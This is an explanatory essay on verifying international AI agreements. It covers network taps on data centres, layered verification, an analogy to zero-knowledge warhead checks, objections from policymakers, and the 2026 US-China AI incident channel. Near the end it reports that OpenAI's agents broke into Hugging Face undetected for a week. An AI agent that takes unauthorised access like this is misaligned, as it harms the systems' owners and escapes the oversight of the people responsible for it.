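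Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a tap on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The taps send the inspectors a hash of everything that passes. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let the state see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The taps also rewrite parts of each message's header that could hide a signal, using random numbers that neither side controls. To produce a random number, each side picks a number in secret and first sends the other its hash, so that neither can choose its number after seeing the other's. Both sides then reveal their numbers and add them up.

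Taps make it hard to get the results of secret computation out of the building unnoticed, but they don't prevent the computation itself. They depend on guards to make sure there is no hidden cable or radio, and the state has to store all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. Like attestation and proofs, they can't reveal a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

### Six layers of checks

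In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on interviews with 18 experts, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification. They don't expect any one method to work without support, though a full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three layers are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters combined with reruns of declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer is meant to detect both false declarations and hidden sites.

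The benefit of several layers depends on how independent they are. If each had an even chance of missing a violation and they failed for unrelated reasons, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. But a small, loyal staff at a secret site could defeat whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at once. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all six layers missing the violation would rise to 6%. If those three were the only layers, the chance would be 50%.

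States could set up the layers that rely on people fairly soon. Baker and colleagues consider the technical layers promising but expect that states could get around them until substantial research has been done. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly judged that most of the mechanisms they examined needed years of development, but that many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice if governments allowed enough physical access. Inspectors can count chips, for example, without new technology. But a government that distrusts its rival will be reluctant to let the rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

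### The comparison with nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A state that promises to dismantle its warheads has to show that they are real without revealing how they work. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. The inspectors start with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. They compare other objects with it by firing neutrons through each one and counting how many reach a set of detectors.

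The raw counts would reveal the design, so the state secretly gives each detector a starting count. Suppose that a detector would register 5,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 1,800 behind the template. The state starts it at 3,200, so a genuine warhead brings it to about 5,000. Every other detector also ends at about 5,000, so the inspectors learn only that the object matches. A fake that lets 2,200 neutrons through would bring the detector to 5,400. Chance variation is about √5,000, or 71, so it would almost never produce a difference of 400.

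The state could cheat by choosing starting counts that give the fake the right total. It therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the object. Half the time, the set rigged for the fake would end up behind the template and give the wrong total. After ten rounds, the chance of cheating undetected is less than one in a thousand.

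Comparing hashes in a trusted facility gives inspectors the same kind of answer about a model. This is easier than comparing warheads in one way, because an exact copy of the weights always has the same hash, so inspectors don't have to allow for chance variation. But while two warheads with tiny differences can still match in a neutron test, changing one weight out of a trillion produces an unrelated hash, so inspectors can't tell from the hashes that an altered model is nearly the same as a declared one.

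The comparison with nuclear warheads fails because model weights can be copied. A state that deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors may still have another copy, whereas dismantling a warhead leaves it with one fewer, since the material is expensive and slow to produce. Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium because they are also scarce and hard to make, but Cankaya and colleagues note that computing power has far more legitimate uses than fissile material. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and then to run a forbidden model, so inspectors have to monitor what chips are doing as well as count them.

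### Objections

Many people doubt that two rivals would ever accept such a system. In a 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, because China might continue. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In the same article, policy researcher Aalok Mehta said he saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

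Supporters can reply that Vance's doubt is a reason to develop verification, since he could then check whether China had paused. Baker and colleagues add that political will can appear quickly after a shock, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Even then, technical checks that take years to develop would be ready in time only if governments had funded them before the crisis.

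Sceptics also object that a determined state would get away with some cheating. Researchers answer that verification only has to make cheating not worth the risk. Suppose a state gains 10 from a violation if it gets away with it and loses 20 if it is caught. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below a third, so a 95% chance should deter it. But if the state believes that a secret model would bring it a decisive military advantage, worth 1,000 on the same scale, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 98%. The objection is therefore strongest when a state expects to gain the most from cheating, unless inspectors could discover the violation early enough to take away the gain.

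Scher and Thiergart warn that an agreement's limit that is safe today may be too loose later, because algorithms keep improving and a secret project may need fewer chips each year. They also describe model testing as an immature science. Even if inspectors proved that a data centre was running the tested model, that model could still be dangerous in a way the tests had missed.

### The US–China incident channel

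The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. According to the Los Angeles Times, their first official talks on AI risks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly because the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls. Later that year both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

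On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

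Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have said that the channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

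The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that a human should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Checking weights would not help much, because a hash can show which model advised a commander but not whether the commander considered the advice before approving it.

According to EconoTimes, Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This assumes that a government knows when one of its country's models is involved. In July, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the last known break-in, so the US government could not have warned anyone before then. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright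 Stonebridge, says both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. He suggests that one trigger could be an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion might not have met that threshold.

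When neither side knows whose model is involved, the channel is more useful for questions than for warnings. A government under attack could describe what it had seen, including times, server names and stolen credentials, and ask the other to have its companies search their records, without accusing anyone. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases largely because both had found the same credentials. Governments could look for such matches by exchanging hashes, which would not reveal credentials the other side did not already have. This works for long random passwords, but it would not hide IPv4 addresses, because there are only about four billion of them and a computer can quickly hash them all.

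A denial through the channel would carry less weight than an admission. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that the attacking agents belong to a company in the other country. If they do, there might still be a 70% chance of a denial, because the company has not noticed or the officials are lying. If they don't, a denial is certain. After a denial, the chance that the agents come from the other country is

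(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 32%

The denial has lowered the suspicion only slightly. Details of the search behind the denial would lower the suspicion further, but they would be sensitive, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both governments can protect such information.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the channel. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent blamed "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese officials may know no more than American ones about who is running a downloaded copy. They could still ask the developer to compare text from the attack with its models, describe how a particular version tends to behave, and check whether a customer had tried something similar on its hosted service.
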